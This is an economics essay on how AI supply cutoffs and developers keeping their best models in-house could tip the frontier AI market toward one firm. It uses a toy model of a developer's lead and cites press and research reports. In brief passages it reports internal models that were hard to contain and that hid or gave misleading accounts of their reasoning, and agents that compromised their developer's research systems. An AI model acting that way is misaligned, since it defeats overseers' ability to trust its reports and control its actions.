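The AI cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 delayed rivals by weeks or months, and most of the affected companies had another supplier. A delay that short can entrench one developer only if it grows. Economists have described several ways this could happen. Most don't require withholding, but one depends on a developer keeping its best model to itself.

### Why the market might tip

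Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) base their argument that the market tends toward concentration on this difference. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Doubling the number of customers halves the training cost per customer. A developer can also spread this cost across industries, because the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday.

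The cost of staying at the frontier keeps growing. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If customers together pay developers $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $1 billion a year, the market has room for 12 developers. At that growth rate, staying at the frontier costs each developer $9 billion a year two years later. If customers' payments above running costs have quadrupled to $48 billion by then, only five developers can cover their costs.

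Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They add that demand for AI is also growing fast, but don't predict which will grow faster. So far investors have funded several competing developers. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts put the 2026 figure at $660 billion. Only a handful of firms can compete at that level of spending.

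Search engines and social networks went through a similar period. Many companies entered, lost money for years and disappeared, until one or a few survivors could set their own prices. Korinek and Vipra attribute this concentration to economies of scale, network effects, data from users and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects are weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. Data from users helps developers improve their models but is not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed in 2024 that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if the leader learns much less than the follower from each extra piece of data.

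Users' habits are a better reason to expect the market to tip toward one developer. In November 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than competitors whose models were about as good, so a developer can keep its customers for some time after losing its technical lead.

Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, for the reasons given in foreclosure theory. They describe two ways a developer can favour some firms without buying any. OpenAI gave a few companies, including the language-learning firm Duolingo, access to GPT-4 before its public release, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI also insisted that its investors, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals. This was an attempt to withhold money from them, the input a young developer needs most, but Nvidia invested in Anthropic 13 months later.

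### What a dominant developer could charge

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, analyze how a monopoly on AI supply would affect other industries. In their model, a foreign monopolist sells AI to firms that make many competing products. It can charge a usage fee on each unit a firm produces and an access fee for using AI at all.

The usage fee raises the cost of every unit, so prices go up. The access fee raises each firm's fixed cost, so the industry can support fewer firms. If customers' total spending stays the same, the number of firms is inversely proportional to that fixed cost. For example, if it costs $4 million to set up a firm and the monopolist adds a $1 million access fee, the fixed cost rises by a quarter and the number of firms falls by a fifth. The actual drop would be larger, because the fees leave the country and people there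 have less to spend.

The monopolist typically raises its fees until firms would be almost as well off with their old methods. When AI arrives, firms stop employing one group of workers, who move into other industries and push down wages there. A higher price for most inputs would lead firms to rehire some of these workers, but firms in this model either adopt AI or do not, so a moderate price rise only makes products more expensive. Workers can therefore lose through both lower wages and higher prices, which Athey and Scott Morton call double harm. If a regulator caps one of the monopolist's two fees, the monopolist raises the other.

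Athey and Scott Morton assume the monopoly from the start, so their model is not evidence that one will form. It does suggest that an entrenched developer would sell to most customers at the highest price they will pay. The developer would have a reason to refuse only those that might become competitors. Athey and Scott Morton also expect open models and fast followers to limit what a leading supplier can charge, so the harm depends on how quickly followers catch up.

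### Keeping the best model in-house

Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop that search engines never had. AI models now do part of the work of building the next model, so a developer with better internal models than its competitors can build its next model faster, which again gives it better internal models. They argue that the leader could pull far enough ahead to dominate the market if further progress does not become too difficult. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and the leader ends up with "a large monopoly".

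When they published this in November 2024, their best evidence was Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. The evidence is much stronger now. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

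These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from better choices of task. A company can also complete half of its delegated tasks automatically and still wait for the other half.

Anthropic uses a different measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

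METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. It is also based on tasks with clear answers, which much real research does not have.

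Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Research methods are an input too, and a developer can withhold them without buying a supplier or turning away a customer. Most laboratories published their methods until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Korinek and Vipra argue that the end of this practice made it harder for newcomers to catch up.

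Developers are also holding back models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some staff want to keep future models internal, while others want to stop training new ones.

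If Anthropic's researchers can use a model that nobody else can buy, they gain an advantage over competitors even if Anthropic withheld it purely for safety. Safety is still a believable motive, because both companies earn their revenue by selling models and lose sales when they hold back the best one. Some of the employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profits and release too much. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt the company.

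Safety rules can slow the internal loop as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents compromised its own research systems. In August, it restricted work with Astra to more secure computers, and researchers' computing use on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week. But they moved most of that computing to other models, so total use hardly changed.

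OpenAI also gives reasons to doubt that the loop will keep accelerating. As agents take over the easy tasks, the hardest ones to automate take up more of the researchers' time and slow the whole process. Experiments also need computing power, which agents cannot supply by working faster. In the company's November interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind Astra. They also said its coding agent had helped produce important insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so this limit may be weakening.

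Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's results to mean that there is no clear bottleneck to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI by itself. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. His main fear is that people would lose control of such a system, which could happen whether there is one leading developer or five. Korinek and Vipra connect recursive self-improvement to a monopoly. The OECD sees a risk that rapid improvements in AI, along with preferential partnerships, could give a handful of companies a definitive advantage.

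### An illustrative model of a lead

A small model helps to separate what withholding does from what the loop does. The numbers in it are invented. Let L be the leader's lead over its nearest rival, measured in months of progress at the pace that was normal before AI sped up research. Each month the lead changes by

x + (r − c) × L.

- x is what the leader gains each month because the rival lacks the withheld input.
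- r is self-reinforcement, the extra progress that each month of lead brings, mainly because the leader's researchers work with better AI.
- c is catch-up, the share of the lead that the rival recovers each month by copying methods, hiring staff or training on the leader's outputs.

Suppose x is 0.1, so the rival loses about three days of progress a month to the cutoff, and that r is 0.1 and c is 0.2. The lead grows from zero, but the rival recovers more as the lead gets larger, so it levels off at x/(c − r), or one month. If the rival then finds a replacement, x drops to zero and the lead halves about every seven months.

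The table keeps x at 0.1 and c at 0.2 and varies r. The lead starts at zero.

| r | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | Settles at half a month |
| 0.1 | 0.7 months | 1 month | Settles at 1 month |
| 0.18 | 1.1 months | 2.6 months | Settles at 5 months |
| 0.2 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | Grows by 0.1 months every month |
| 0.3 | 2.1 months | 30 months | Runs away |

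Outcomes differ little in the first year, even between a lead that will fade and one that will keep growing. A competition authority that waited to see which kind of lead it faced might act too late.

Whether the lead keeps growing depends on r and c, not on the size of x. When c is larger than r, the lead levels off, and doubling x only doubles the level it reaches. When r is larger than c, any lead keeps growing even without a cutoff. For example, with r at 0.3 and c at 0.2, a developer that starts three months ahead and withholds nothing is 9.4 months ahead a year later. A cutoff would add another 2.1 months.

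Buying a toolmaker and closing it to rivals mostly affects x. Conduct that changes r or c could do more lasting harm. Keeping the leader's newest model in-house raises r, which would be small if the leader sold the model immediately and rivals could use it in their own research. Stopping competitors from training on a model's outputs lowers c. A decline in open models would also lower c, and this could happen if the owner of the main site for sharing them neglected it.

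METR's figures allow a rough guess at r. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic gains an extra 0.9 months of progress each month, of which AI assistance may explain about 0.7. If that help built up evenly over a year, a rival whose tools are one month older gains about 0.06 months less progress each month. If most of the help arrived within the past six months, the figure is about 0.12. The guess assumes that the rival cannot use Anthropic's newer models and that its tools lag as far behind as the rest of its work.

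The model treats r as constant, although r would shrink if new ideas became harder to find or if computing power ran short. It also has only one rival and does not include how many customers a month's lead would bring.

### How quickly rivals have caught up

OpenAI's rivals are the best documented case of AI developers catching up with a leader. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that September Korinek and Vipra wrote that no other model came close. A year after the release, Anthropic briefly took first place in a ranking based on users' comparisons of models' answers. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. OpenAI's best model still led the ranking, but users preferred it to Google's in only about 55 percent of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

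If OpenAI was a year ahead in March 2023 and one month ahead in November 2024, its lead shrank by about 12 percent a month. AI did little of the research in those years, so nearly all of that change was catch-up, and c was about 0.12. The guess for r above was 0.06 to 0.12. If r is 0.06, a cutoff with x at 0.1 would give a lead of less than two months. If r is 0.12, the lead would never stop growing. These inputs are far too crude to show which value of r is right, but they put r close enough to c that evidence from 2023 and 2024 can no longer rule out a runaway lead.

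More recent evidence from the OECD suggests that AI developers catch up with each other quickly. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model typically keeps such a position for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 6 percent a month. A developer without close competitors would have had little reason to cut prices that fast.

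The count of eight overstates how many developers are close to the top, because a cheap model can offer the best performance for its price while being much weaker than the strongest model. Customers' bills may not have fallen with prices, because agents use far more computing per task than chatbots.

Open models limit how far a cutoff can set a rival back. The best ones trail the leading closed models by some months, so a rival that lost access to every closed model would be set back only by those months, as long as someone keeps releasing strong open models. But developers release them for their own reasons and can stop. Meta, for example, gave away its Llama models partly because it was behind and made its money from advertising.

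A lead is also hard to keep because many business customers use several providers. Programmers can switch models in Grok Build with one command, and OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell by almost half in about two years. Consumers switch less, and Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly subscriptions discourage them from signing up with more than one provider.

All of these measures cover only models on sale. If the leaders keep their strongest models in-house, prices can keep falling and new developers can keep reaching the public frontier while the real gap widens. Outsiders know little about the unreleased models. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. At least two developers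 therefore have models well beyond what they sell, which is some evidence that neither is far ahead of the other, but little evidence of how far behind the rest are.

A slowdown could help or hinder developers trying to catch up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. If only the leaders slowed down, followers would catch up faster. Rules that held every developer to the same pace could instead preserve the current ranking, because followers could no longer move faster than the leaders.

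### Where a cutoff would last longest

The layers of the AI supply chain differ in how long a rival would need to replace a lost input and in who would want to withhold that input. The times in the table are rough judgements based on past cutoffs and on how long each input takes to make.

| Input | Time to replace it | Who would gain by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Years to design and make new ones, perhaps a year to move to another supplier's | Google and Amazon, which also build models; Nvidia has little reason |
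| Models on sale | Days to weeks while several are about equally good | Any developer with a competing product |
| Tools | Weeks to months | Mostly buyers that want the engineers |
| Agents on sale | Days to months, depending on how much work a customer has built around them | Any developer with a competing product |
| Models and agents kept in-house | As long as the lead lasts | The leading developer |

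Losing access to new chips would hurt a developer longest. It would keep the chips it had, as Kiva's customers kept their robots, but the computing used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. After one year without new chips, the developer would train its next model with about a quarter of the computing its competitors used. Finding replacements would be slow, because chips take years to design and factories cannot expand quickly. The OECD therefore lists foreclosure among the main risks in the supply of AI chips, along with dependence on a few suppliers.

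The companies that could withhold key supplies have limited power or little reason to use it. Nvidia gains from having many customers, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If one stopped supplying it, Anthropic could turn to the other two, though it might wait a long time for enough chips. A cutoff by all three would devastate Anthropic, but they would have to act together, and each would gain by supplying it while the others refused.

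Models on sale are the easiest to withhold and usually the easiest to replace. If one model became much better than the rest, though, customers would have no equivalent to switch to. Tools fall in between, and a developer that lost one could increasingly have an agent write a replacement. This makes agents more important to researchers than any single tool.

In OpenAI's autumn 2026 survey of its researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and a real cutoff would do less harm because a rival that lost one developer's agents would buy another's. But if the answers are anywhere near right, having clearly worse agents would set a laboratory back about as much as losing a sizeable part of its chips.

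The most lasting advantage would come from research agents that a developer never sells. Rivals cannot buy anything as good, and they cannot claim breach of contract. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by requiring developers to share research results and by giving outsiders quick access to the most capable tools. They attach a safety caveat to such sharing, which matters more now than in 2024 because many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI consider those tools too dangerous to release.
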